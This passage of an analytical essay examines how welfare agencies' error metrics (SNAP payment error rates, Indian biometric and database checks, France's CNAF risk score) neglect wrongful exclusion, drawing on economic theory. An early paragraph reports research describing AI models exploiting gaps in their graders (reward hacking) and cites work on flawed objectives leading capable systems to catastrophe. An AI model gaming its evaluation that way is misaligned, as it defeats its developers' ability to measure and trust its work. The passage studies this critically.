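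These assumptions are strong. Attention to one task rarely displaces all attention to another. C₁₂ can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should then reward the measured task more. For example, a welfare office that builds an accurate population register to catch duplicate claims may also find people who are missing from its list, so rewarding low leakage would also reduce exclusion. But if the same staff must choose between checking files and visiting villages, the reward does harm.

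Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics firms. Where individual sales were hard to measure, these firms tended to use their own sales staff, who usually have weaker incentives, rather than independent agents on commission. This pattern fits the theory that firms weaken incentives when they cannot measure important work, but it does not show how much work salespeople neglect when commissions are high.

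Wang and Huang apply the model to AI systems that divide a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of an answer, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the system puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would want. They conclude that reward hacking, where a model exploits gaps in its grader, is a structural result of training and not a bug that developers can fix. The theorem supports this claim less strongly than they state it, because it gives no minimum size for the shortfall, which can be negligible if λ is close to zero. They also accept that work on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

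### How bad an omission can get

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when leaving something out of an objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as it can go.

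Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. Its score would go up, so the process would not have settled.

The result need not be a disaster when the omitted attributes fall to their minimum. In one of their examples, a content recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two, zero for the others, and a total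 of 14.1.

Under the second theorem, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The main condition is that for every utility level, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, each attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

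The first theorem fits a leakage score well. The omitted attribute is the number of eligible people who get the benefit, and an office that pursues its score without limit reduces this number to its minimum of zero, as in the top row of the table. The second theorem fits poorly because the true loss cannot exceed 1,500. Even the first theorem does not apply when the number of places is fixed. The model assumes that the robot can always convert an omitted attribute into a mentioned one, but with fixed places the office gains nothing on its score by taking a place from an eligible person.

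Both theorems also assume that the robot optimizes to the end and that nobody revises its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility can rise if the robot must leave the omitted attributes untouched, or if the person updates the objective often enough and the robot does not waste resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed, flawed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The welfare example follows a mild version of this pattern, since the first cut in leakage reduces the true loss and later cuts increase it.

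### A mistake in the score or a choice about weights

A government may decide that wrongful payments are worse than wrongful exclusions. If it sets a = 3 and b = 1, the bar is 0.75 and the office should admit only the first group. The 10 percent cap led to the same decision, so the decision alone does not show whether anyone meant to exclude 320 eligible people.

The cap admits the group at 0.9 and refuses the group at 0.7, which makes sense only if the threshold for admission lies between them. An exclusion must then be between one-ninth and three-sevenths as bad as an inclusion. A researcher can ask the officials who chose the cap whether they accept this range. If they do, critics can dispute their choice on moral or political grounds. If they say that exclusion is the worse error, as Cornia and Stewart held, then the cap is misspecified by their own standard.

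*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating kidneys from deceased donors, makes such a choice explicit. It gives wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal allocation sequence a weight of 1 and wrongly taking it out a weight of 0.5, so a kidney stays in the sequence if the probability that it belongs there is at least 2/3. The paper also reports results for six other weights on wrongly taking a kidney out, all specified in advance. They range from 0.1 to 9, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10 as the weight rises. A surgeon who disagrees with 0.5 can look at the results for another value.

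Weighting both errors equally is also a choice, though people often make it without noticing. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers judged their yes-or-no classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases decided correctly, which gives both errors the same weight. They point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, contrary to most legal and ethical traditions.

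A weight of zero is much harder to defend as a deliberate choice, because it implies that the government should pay nobody if there is any doubt about who is eligible. A government that believed this would have no reason to run the programme.

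## The payment error rate in United States food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives poor households in the United States a monthly sum to spend on groceries. In fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, it paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people. The federal government has always covered the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. To check those decisions, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes a payment error rate for every state each year. The rate excludes wrongful refusals. A July 2025 law ties large sums of money to it.

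### The formula

Each month, states draw a random sample of the households they pay and work out again what each should have received. USDA repeats some of these reviews and adjusts the state's result. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, a working paper from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), writes the rate as

R = Σ f(Bᵢ) / Σ Bᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the benefit that household i received. The counted error f(Bᵢ) is the gap between this sum and the correct one, in either direction. If the household is eligible and the gap is $58 or less, the counted error is zero. If the household is ineligible, its whole benefit counts.

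The payment error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 percent, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4 percent. Some cases count as errors even though the household got exactly the right amount, and since 2022 this can happen because a landlord's form lacks a phone number.

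The $58 tolerance applies to FY2026. USDA adjusts it each year for food costs. It was $5 until 1999 and $50 in 2012 and 2013, then fell to $37 in 2014, so error rates from different periods are not directly comparable. The national rate was 10.93 percent in FY2024, according to USDA (2025), and 10.62 percent in FY2025, according to USDA (2026). The FY2025 rate mostly reflects how states operated before the new law.

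### What the 2025 law charges

Public Law 119-21, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes states pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time, starting in October 2027. Each state's share depends on its error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

California's households received $12.6 billion in FY2025, so a 15 percent share would cost the state $1.9 billion a year. Because the state's share rises in steps, lowering its error rate from 10.0 to 9.9 percent would save California about $630 million, while lowering it from 13 to 11 percent would save nothing.

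The share a state pays generally depends on its error rate from three years earlier. For FY2028, the first year, a state may choose between its FY2025 and FY2026 rates, and for FY2029 it must use the FY2026 rate. But, oddly, a state with a rate above 13.33 percent in FY2025 pays nothing until FY2029, and one with a rate above that threshold in FY2026 pays nothing until FY2030. Corinth notes that this exception was reportedly a concession to Alaska's senators, whose state has the highest error rate in the country. By Brookings's count, FY2025 rates would exempt nine states in FY2028 for low error, and six states and the District of Columbia for high error. The other 35 states would pay something, and 13 of them would pay the full 15 percent.

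A state just above 13.33 percent therefore has a reason to stay there. Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure*, an opinion piece in favour of cost sharing, reports that New Mexico officials admitted slowing down tighter verification to qualify for the exemption. If that is accurate, the state was responding to an incentive the law created.

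Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that congressional negotiators agreed in early December to postpone the cost shares until FY2030, although Congress has yet to pass the farm bill. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) opposes a delay, arguing that it would let high-error states keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. If the bill keeps the three-year lag, the FY2027 rate will set the first shares. That year began in October 2026, so the delay would give states little respite.

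### A second error rate, for refusals

USDA audits refusals through a separate measure, CAPER, which its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes as covering households whose benefits a state denied, terminated or suspended. The rate was 44.5 percent in FY2023. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives 43.81 percent for FY2024, with state rates from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia. USDA was due to release the FY2025 rate at the end of June 2026 but does not appear to have published a national figure.

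CAPER counts faulty procedures as well as inaccurate decisions. Faulty procedures include an unclear notice, a notice that the state never sent, and a correct decision that came late. Of every 1,000 negative actions in FY2023, about 445 had at least one fault, but reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in only about 170. People often misread CAPER as the share of eligible people whom states turn away. For example, FRAC (2026) incorrectly writes in an explainer on error rates that a rate above 50 means that a state has wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants.

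The other mistake is to read the rate as a share of eligible people, when its denominator is the number of negative actions. Suppose that 3,400 eligible households apply to an office, which wrongly refuses 170 of them and rightly refuses 830 ineligible households. Then 17 percent of its refusals are wrong, but it has refused only 5 percent of the eligible applicants.

CAPER can also understate exclusion. Applicants must complete an interview, and FRAC notes that if they cannot reach a caseworker, the state can deny them for missing it and record the denial as proper. CAPER would count a faulty notice about the missed interview as an error, but not an unanswered call. Fortune (2024) reported that missed-interview denials affected as many as 40 percent of otherwise eligible applicants among working families and college students.

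States have little to lose from a high CAPER. USDA requires a corrective action plan from any state above the national average, but that average rises when states in general get worse, as they did between FY2016, when it was 23 percent, and FY2023. USDA also used to pay bonuses to states that performed well, including those with a low CAPER, until Congress abolished them in the 2018 Farm Bill. The loss of the bonuses cannot explain the whole rise, since the rate had already reached 38 percent in FY2018. But without them, USDA measures wrongful refusals and hardly penalises them, while payment errors can cost a state hundreds of millions of dollars.

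In FY2024, states with low payment error rates also tended to have low CAPERs. The correlation between the two rates was about +0.46 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. South Dakota had the lowest rate on both measures, and Georgia was among the worst on both. Utah was one exception, with a payment error rate of 5.7 percent and a CAPER of 67 percent. If states had been lowering their payment error rates through wrongful refusals, the correlation should have been negative. The pattern suggests that a well-run office makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The data predate the 2025 law, though, and a state that needs a lower payment error rate within a year may not have time to improve how its offices are run.

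### Which households raise the rate

Critics of the law often say that a state loses nothing on its error rate by refusing an eligible household. Corinth shows that this is not quite right. Suppose a state has paid total benefits T with total counted errors F, and it enrols one more household with benefit B and expected error f. The new rate is (F + f)/(T + B), which is lower than the old rate F/T exactly when

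f/B < F/T.

Enrolling a household therefore lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

Suppose a state pays $1 million a month in benefits with an error rate of 10 percent, and two eligible households are each owed $300 a month. One is a retired couple on a fixed pension. Such households rarely produce errors, so the expected error might be $6, or 2 percent. The other is a waiter whose hours change every week and who shares a flat with a cousin who may or may not count as part of the household. The expected error there might be $60, or 20 percent. Adding a hundred households like the first lowers the state's rate to 9.77 percent, and adding a hundred like the second raises it to 10.29 percent. The formula gives the state a reason to seek out households like the couple's and avoid those like the waiter's, although both qualify.

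Corinth adds that a state with a high error rate has more to gain from new enrolments, and that very poor people who clearly qualify for large benefits would be ideal recruits. This is true at the margin, but as a state removes households with above-average expected error, its rate falls, and households that used to lower the rate begin to raise it. A state that only minimised its rate would end up with only the households with the lowest expected error. States don't have to go that far to avoid the charge, because it is zero for any rate below 6 percent.

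The same reasoning shows how much weight the rate gives to wrongful exclusion. If the only doubt about a household is whether it is eligible, with probability p, the expected error share is 1 − p, and enrolling the household should lower the rate R when p > 1 − R. At a rate of 10 percent, the bar is 0.9. By the threshold rule a/(a + b), that bar is right for someone who thinks a wrongful exclusion is one-ninth as bad as a wrongful inclusion. At a rate of 6 percent, the bar is 0.94 and the ratio is about one-sixteenth. The weight on exclusion is therefore small but not zero, and it shrinks as a state's error rate falls.

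The payment error rate also counts an underpayment more heavily than an overpayment of the same size, because it divides total error by the benefits paid, which an overpayment increases and an underpayment reduces. In a state with a single household that is owed $300, a $100 overpayment gives an error rate of 100/400, or 25 percent, and a $100 underpayment gives 100/200, or 50 percent. The difference is smaller in a large state. At an error rate of 10 percent, each extra dollar of benefits offsets 10 cents of error, so a $1 overpayment has a net effect of 90 cents of error and a $1 underpayment has a net effect of $1.10.

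| State's mistake | Counted error | Benefits paid, compared with the correct amount | Net effect, in dollars of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpays an eligible household by $58 | $0 | +$58 | −$5.80 |
| Overpays an eligible household by $100 | $100 | +$100 | +$90 |
| Underpays an eligible household by $100 | $100 | −$100 | +$110 |
| Refuses an eligible household owed $300 | $0 | −$300 | +$30 |
| Pays $300 to an ineligible household | $300 | +$300 | +$270 |

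An underpayment of $100 raises the error rate as much as an overpayment of $122. Corinth calculates that the equivalent overpayment is $111 in a state with a 5 percent error rate and $135 in one with a 15 percent rate. An overpayment within the tolerance lowers the rate, so a state would get its lowest rate by overpaying every eligible household by $58, although deliberately paying the wrong amount is illegal.

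The fourth row matters most for exclusion. Refusing a household that is owed $300 raises the error rate about a quarter as much as underpaying it by $100. A caseworker who is sure that a family qualifies but cannot determine its income can either approve a benefit that may be far from the correct amount or refuse the family for missing paperwork. Refusing is often safer for the state. Corinth suggests dividing errors by the benefits households were owed rather than those they received. This would treat over- and underpayments alike, but refused households would still be missing from the sample.

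### A test across states

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.3 percent. Corinth uses the law's transitional rules to test whether the cost shares were responsible. A lower FY2026 error rate matters most to states in the middle range, between 6 and 13.33 percent, because it can reduce their bills in both FY2028 and FY2029. Arizona, for example, could save about $600 million over the two years by getting below 6 percent. States already below 6 percent owe nothing in FY2028 whatever happens, and states above 13.33 percent can avoid paying by staying there. If the incentive drove the fall, caseloads should have dropped most in the middle group.

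| FY2024 error rate | States, including D.C. | Incentive to cut the FY2026 rate | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 8 | Weak | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | Strong | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | None | −7.2% |

The averages differ in the expected direction, but only slightly. Corinth then compares how each group's caseload changed month by month, relative to June 2025 and to the group below 6 percent, and finds no statistically significant differences. Leaving out Arizona removes almost all the gap between the middle group and the low-error group. When Corinth weights states by caseload, the pattern disappears, and if anything the states with no incentive saw the largest fall.

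This is decent evidence against the idea that each state cut its rolls in proportion to what it stood to save, but much weaker evidence that the cost shares had no effect. As Corinth acknowledges, the method compares states with one another, so it cannot detect a response that they all share. Such a response is plausible because each state's FY2027 error rate will set its share in FY2030, with no exemptions, and officials who need to change their procedures have reason to start early.

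The grouping of states is also imprecise. USDA did not publish the FY2025 rates until June 2026, after the period of the study, so Corinth sorts states by their FY2024 rates. Five of the ten states in the top group, including New York and Florida, were below 13.33 percent in FY2025. Officials in New York, where the FY2024 rate was 14.1 percent, could hardly have relied on the exemption and may have worked as hard to cut errors as officials anywhere else. Sorting by FY2025 rates gives similar results, but officials did not have those figures at the time.

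A more basic problem is that the test measures only the size of the caseload. By Corinth's own account, the formula encourages states to enrol easy cases and avoid difficult ones, which could raise or lower the total. A state could turn away thousands of eligible waiters, enrol as many pensioners, and show no change. A test for wrongful exclusion would need to track hard-to-verify eligible households separately, and monthly caseload totals do not identify them.

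### Rival explanations of the fall

The decline continued after April. The *SNAP Tracker* from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that participation fell by 5.7 million people, nearly 14 percent, between July 2025 and August 2026. It attributes part of the decline to the cost shares but notes that the decline began before the law.

CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* goes further and calls the cost shares the most likely reason participation fell more than official forecasts predicted. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had expected average participation to be 2.8 million lower in FY2026 than in FY2025, but the actual drop was heading for 4.5 million. CBO assumed that the cost shares would have no effect before 2028, so an early response by states could explain the difference. But CBO could also have underestimated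 the decline that was already under way or the effect of the new work requirements, which now cover people aged 55 to 64 and parents whose youngest child is at least 14.

AEI's *Understanding the Recent Declines in SNAP Participation* (2026) argues that the caseload was due to fall. It rose from about 37 million people to 43 million at the start of the pandemic and did not return to its old level when unemployment did. Participation was still above its pre-pandemic level when AEI published this in April. By July 2026 it had dropped below that level, to 36.1 million, so a return to normal can no longer explain the whole decline. AEI accepts that some of the decline is hard to account for. Florida and Georgia, which together with Arizona made up almost a third of it, had no work-requirement waivers to lose.

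The law's new restrictions are aimed mainly at adults, yet children account for 42 percent of the fall in the 29 states for which CBPP has data. Many families therefore probably lost benefits for reasons other than the new eligibility rules. These families may still no longer have qualified, since children also leave the programme when a parent's income rises. ABC News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, reports that it was too early to say how many of those who left no longer met the requirements and how many had missed a deadline or lacked a document.

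There is better evidence that states changed their procedures because of the error rate. In a survey by the American Public Human Services Association, cited by Corinth, 74 percent of 39 state agencies had revised their interviews and added probing questions. CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states that respond to the law's SNAP provisions. Legislators in nine states proposed requiring every applicant who is a US citizen to document their citizenship. More checks can catch real mistakes, but caseworkers who spend longer on each interview have less time to answer the phone, as multitask theory would predict.

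### Arizona

Arizona's caseload fell by 50 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, far more than any other state's. Its error rate had risen from 8.8 percent in FY2024 to 10.8 percent in FY2025, which would cost the state about $293 million a year. The state set a goal of getting below 6 percent in FY2026.

It pursued this goal mainly by asking for more proof. Arizona Agenda reports that in September 2025 the state stopped accepting applicants' own word on matters such as household size, utility costs and medical spending. One woman who lived alone had to get someone to confirm this in a signed statement with a name, address and phone number. Interviews also became harder to complete. *New SNAP requirements from congressional Republicans take effect in Arizona* (Arizona PBS, 2026) reports that applicants can no longer interview in person and must speak to the agency by phone within a set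 time. *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews* (Sanchez, 2026) links the drop in recipients to dropped calls. An applicant who loses benefits this way may add nothing to either error rate, because the payment error rate covers only people who are paid and the denial can count as proper under CAPER.

The fall in participation has other possible causes besides the cost shares. KGUN 9 reports that the number of eligibility staff fell 36 percent, from 1,370 in July 2024 to 880 in July 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the law, so the cut cannot have been a response to it, and an understaffed office would have struggled with new rules regardless of the penalties. ProPublica reports that state officials attribute the fall in participation to their swift introduction of the law's other changes, including the work requirements. Its interviews suggest that harder applications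 and staff cuts also led the state to deny eligible people. All of these causes probably contributed and made each other worse, since asking for more documents does more harm when there are too few staff to process them.

Some of Arizona's lost caseload has come back. CBPP put the loss since July 2025 at 473,793 people, or 52 percent, in April 2026, and its tracker shows a loss of 389,760, or 43 percent, in October. Federal eligibility rules did not loosen in between, so many of the roughly 84,000 people who account for the difference may have qualified all along, although some could be new applicants whose circumstances had changed. Finding out how many eligible people are still without benefits would require sampling the households that Arizona refused or removed, including those it recorded as having missed an interview.

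## Identity checks and fraud models in welfare programmes

Arizona tried to cut payment errors by asking applicants for more proof. Other governments use automated systems that check recipients' identities, search databases for signs that a family does not qualify, or predict which families the state is overpaying. Agencies adopt these systems to reduce leakage, which is easier to see than exclusion. Few set up a comparison that would show how many eligible people are excluded, though this was done in the Indian state of Jharkhand.

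### Fingerprints for grain in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System entitles about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain. The government ships the grain to local dealers, who are supposed to sell each household its monthly ration, but some sell part of the grain on the open market. The state of Jharkhand began to require a member of the household to give a fingerprint at the shop, and a machine compared the fingerprint with those in Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The check works only if somebody has linked the household's ration card to an Aadhaar number.

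Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a randomised trial. The state introduced the machines in some sub-districts before others, in random order, and those still waiting served as a control group. The economists then compared the grain the government shipped with the grain households received:

leakage = grain shipped − grain received.

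The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10 percent less.

A fingerprint shows who came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. The state kept shipping grain as before whatever the machines recorded, so turning away a household without a linked number saved the government nothing. Any grain that household lost counted as leakage under the formula above.

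In 2017 the state added a second reform, reconciliation, which reduced each dealer's next shipment by the amount of grain the dealer should still have had in stock, according to the machines' records. Leakage then fell a great deal, but households also received significantly less.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose the state ships a dealer 1,000 kg a month, customers collect 800 kg, and the dealer sells the other 200 kg illegally. If the state reconciles after one month, its records show 200 kg in stock, so it ships 800 kg. A dealer who stops stealing can still serve every customer, so the whole saving comes from leakage. If the state waits three months, its records show 600 kg in stock, so it ships only 400 kg. The dealer has already sold that 600 kg, so customers get 400 kg instead of 800. Of the 600 kg the state saves, 400 kg is food its customers should have received.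 Jharkhand charged dealers for grain that had gone missing since the machines arrived, so the backlog was large. The state could have avoided much of the harm by writing off the old stock and reconciling only from then on.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. That total includes losses from other parts of the reforms as well as the fingerprint requirement, and many of these people may have lost their rations only temporarily.

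The evidence is stronger for authentication than for reconciliation. The estimates for authentication come from the random order in which sub-districts received it. Reconciliation had no such control group, so its estimates rely on changes over time, and other events in the same months could have contributed. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder by Drèze and other critics, says the economists' public summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage fell, when the study had produced none. This is a fair criticism of the summaries, but it does not show that leakage didn't fall. Authentication also helped indirectly, because the state needed the machines' records to reconcile dealers' stocks in this way.

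In a review of a decade of research on biometric checks in India, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a way to collect benefits when the machine is offline. They also advise governments to use authentication to improve recipients' experience and not to put fiscal savings first.

### Telangana's search for disqualifying records

Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents, uses software called Samagra Vedika to look for reasons to deny families ration cards. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation, reports that Posidex Technologies built the software in 2016 to profile people of interest for the Hyderabad police, and that the state tried it on food rations the same year. It combines records from as many as 30 government databases.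 A family is ineligible if its income is above a limit, if it owns a car, if it runs a business such as a shop, or if any member has a regular job. When the software finds a record of any of these that matches the family closely enough, it tags the family as ineligible.

Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software uses machine learning to decide whether two records belong to the same person. The state refused to release the code, saying that the company had rights over it, so outsiders cannot tell how close a match has to be. The software searches for grounds to remove a family, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it also searches for poor families without a card.

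Because one match is enough to disqualify a family, small error rates add up. The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports that the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling cards. If each of 17 independent checks had a 1 percent chance of wrongly disqualifying an eligible family, the family's overall chance of being wrongly disqualified would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16 percent.

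Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's rations because the software wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, she traced the car's real owner, and officials admitted the mistake. They then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which was untrue according to the Pulitzer Center report.

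Telangana argues that the older system was worse. Jayesh Ranjan, who heads the state's information technology department, told Al Jazeera that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The rules also let officials overrule the software if they give reasons and evidence. But Al Jazeera found that officials often sided with the software even after families had proved their case.

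Ranjan also told South First that the software filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024). This may be a real reduction in leakage, but the figure does not measure how many genuine applications the software rejected. The government has said separately that the software attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and the government says it has corrected most of these errors. Even a 5 percent error rate can mean that many of the families flagged are eligible. Suppose 1,000 families apply and 100 of them are ineligible. Software that catches 95 percent of the ineligible families flags 95 of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the 900 eligible families, that adds 45, so about a third of the flagged families are eligible.

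### What the recheck found

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to carry out field verification of all the ration cards it had cancelled. The News Minute reports more than 1.9 million cancelled cards, and Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports 2.1 million (a lakh is 100,000). In practice, the state worked through applications for verification. It received 491,899 applications, had processed 205,734 by July 2022, and approved 15,471 of those processed, or 7.5 percent.

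Al Jazeera concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards. The recheck shows that thousands of families without cards were entitled to them, but it cannot give a reliable rate for all the cards, because the applicants were not a random sample. Families who knew they qualified had more reason to apply, which would make the rate too high. But some eligible families may never have heard of the recheck, and officials could refuse an applicant on new grounds, as they did with Bee, which would make it too low. The software was also not responsible for every wrongful cancellation. Telangana cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, and the first of those years was before the software was introduced.

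Cases like Bee's show how the software makes mistakes, but not how many more or fewer eligible families it excludes than officials did before. If Telangana had introduced the software first in randomly chosen districts, researchers could have measured this by surveying poor families, including those who never complained, and comparing how many lacked a card in districts with and without the software. They could also have tested whether the software reduced leakage. In Jharkhand, the machines alone did not reduce leakage, and researchers could not have learned this from the complaints of people the machines turned away.

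Telangana first called all the cancelled cards fraudulent and said that removing them had saved large sums. Posidex advertises that its product can save a state a few billion rupees a year. Such totals normally multiply the number of people removed by what each would have cost. Removing Bee's family therefore adds as much to the total as removing a family that really owns a car, so the measure counts an exclusion error as a success. This is worse than SNAP's payment error rate, which leaves wrongful refusals out of the score.

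David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Al Jazeera that the cost of these systems adds to the pressure, because the state has to find enough fraud to justify the expense. Ranjan dismissed such concerns as misgivings and said that the state, like others, tries to minimise both kinds of error. To support this claim, the state would need to publish both error rates, which it could estimate by visiting random samples of the families it removed and the families it kept.

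Telangana kept the software after the court's order, and in January 2024 South First reported that the state was using it to process applications for new cards. Removing cards is also a national policy. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports that India's states and territories have deleted 24.9 million cards since 2020. The reasons varied, and the total doesn't show how many of the families who lost cards were eligible.

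### The French risk score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a statistical model to help choose which households its inspectors check. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, and the amounts depend largely on what people declare about their income, work and families. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the version introduced in January 2026. The model ranks households by risk but, unlike Samagra Vedika, does not decide who is eligible. An inspector who checks a household may find that CNAF has paid it too much or too little.

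The model predicts whether CNAF has overpaid a household by at least €600 in total over at least six months. The previous version, designed in 2018, had the same target. An underpaid household doesn't meet this target, however large the underpayment. CNAF built the new model from 12,000 households that it had selected at random and checked, 18 percent of which met the target. Because the selection was random, the model did not learn only from households that an earlier model had picked out. The checks also found underpayments, so CNAF could have tried to predict those too.

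CNAF defends this choice on the grounds that overpayments are more common and that 60 percent of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. If those shares apply to sums of money, and the two errors started out equal, six euros of overpayment would remain uncorrected for every euro of underpayment. An agency with few inspectors could reasonably look for overpayments first, unless it thought an underpaid euro was more than six times as bad as an overpaid one. But that would justify giving underpayments a low priority, not ignoring them, and a poor family can suffer from an underpayment that takes a year to correct. CNAF says it also uses its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits, particularly the in-work benefit *prime d'activité*, but that work is separate from the risk score.

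The model is a logistic regression, in which each trait multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) that a household meets the target. For example, in the part of the model that covers the period before CNAF began pre-filling people's income declarations, receiving more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité* multiplies the odds by 2.7 compared with receiving none. Having a legal guardian multiplies the odds by 0.3, because guardians help people declare correctly.

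One trait in the new model could affect people trying to correct an underpayment. CNAF now fills in claimants' income from employers' records, and if the figure is too high, the household may receive too little. The score rises by a factor of 2.9 if a household has lowered the figure in at least two quarterly declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and no specialist unit has checked the change. If this factor multiplies the odds, like the others, it raises an 18 percent risk to 39 percent. According to minutes of the agency's ethics committee (CNAF, 2025), such corrections are very rare and mostly mistaken. That justifies checking them, but claimants who correct a real error also become more likely to face an inspection.

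### What French inspectors find

The model selected 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1 percent of all checks, but these included nearly half of inspectors' in-person checks. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) gives the sums that each type of check found in 2025, whether or not the model had selected the household.

| Type of check | Number | Overpayments found | Underpayments found | Underpayments as a share of the total |
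|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison of records | 27.5 million | €243m | €200m | 45% |
| Review of documents | 1.6 million | €607m | €152m | 20% |
| Check in person | 83,196 | €420m | €57m | 12% |

The checks return money to claimants as well as to the state. Underpayments make up the smallest share in the type of check that relies most on the risk score. This may be because a model trained to find overpayments directs inspectors away from underpaid households, or because visits are better at uncovering undeclared income or partners. CNAF plans to compare the results of the model and of random selection, including underpayments found, which should help to separate the two explanations.

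Wrongful decisions after a check are harder to assess. CNAF's plan for monitoring the model covers the overpayments and underpayments that inspectors find, the groups they check most, and how far they follow the score. It doesn't track how many overpayment decisions the agency or a court later reverses. If an inspector wrongly decided that a family owed money, the model would therefore look more accurate.

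CNAF stresses that inspectors decide whom to check, using other information and planning their visits to save travel, but they work from a list that puts the highest scores first. According to ethics committee minutes quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court submission by the digital rights group and its allies, inspectors check nearly all of the top 1 percent. Their discretion therefore seems to have little effect on who gets checked at the top of the list, although an inspector still examines each case. According to the minutes of a November 2025 working group, also published by CNAF (2025), there is a real risk that a court would treat the process as an automated decision if the score proves decisive.

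The submission is part of a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 25 organisations were asking for a ban by January 2026. They argue that the score discriminates against people on low incomes, among others. CNAF accepts that the model selects poorer households more often than richer ones, but says this follows from the rules, because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. It adds that households with no income would be checked more often under random selection.

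CNAF has published the new model's code and coefficients and set up the ethics committee. It left out nationality, sex and address as predictors. From March 2026, checks prompted by the model must be at least 24 months apart, up from 12 or 18. The model's target is still overpayment alone. CNAF expects the model to cover a wider group of households, because benefits have risen with inflation while the €600 threshold has not.

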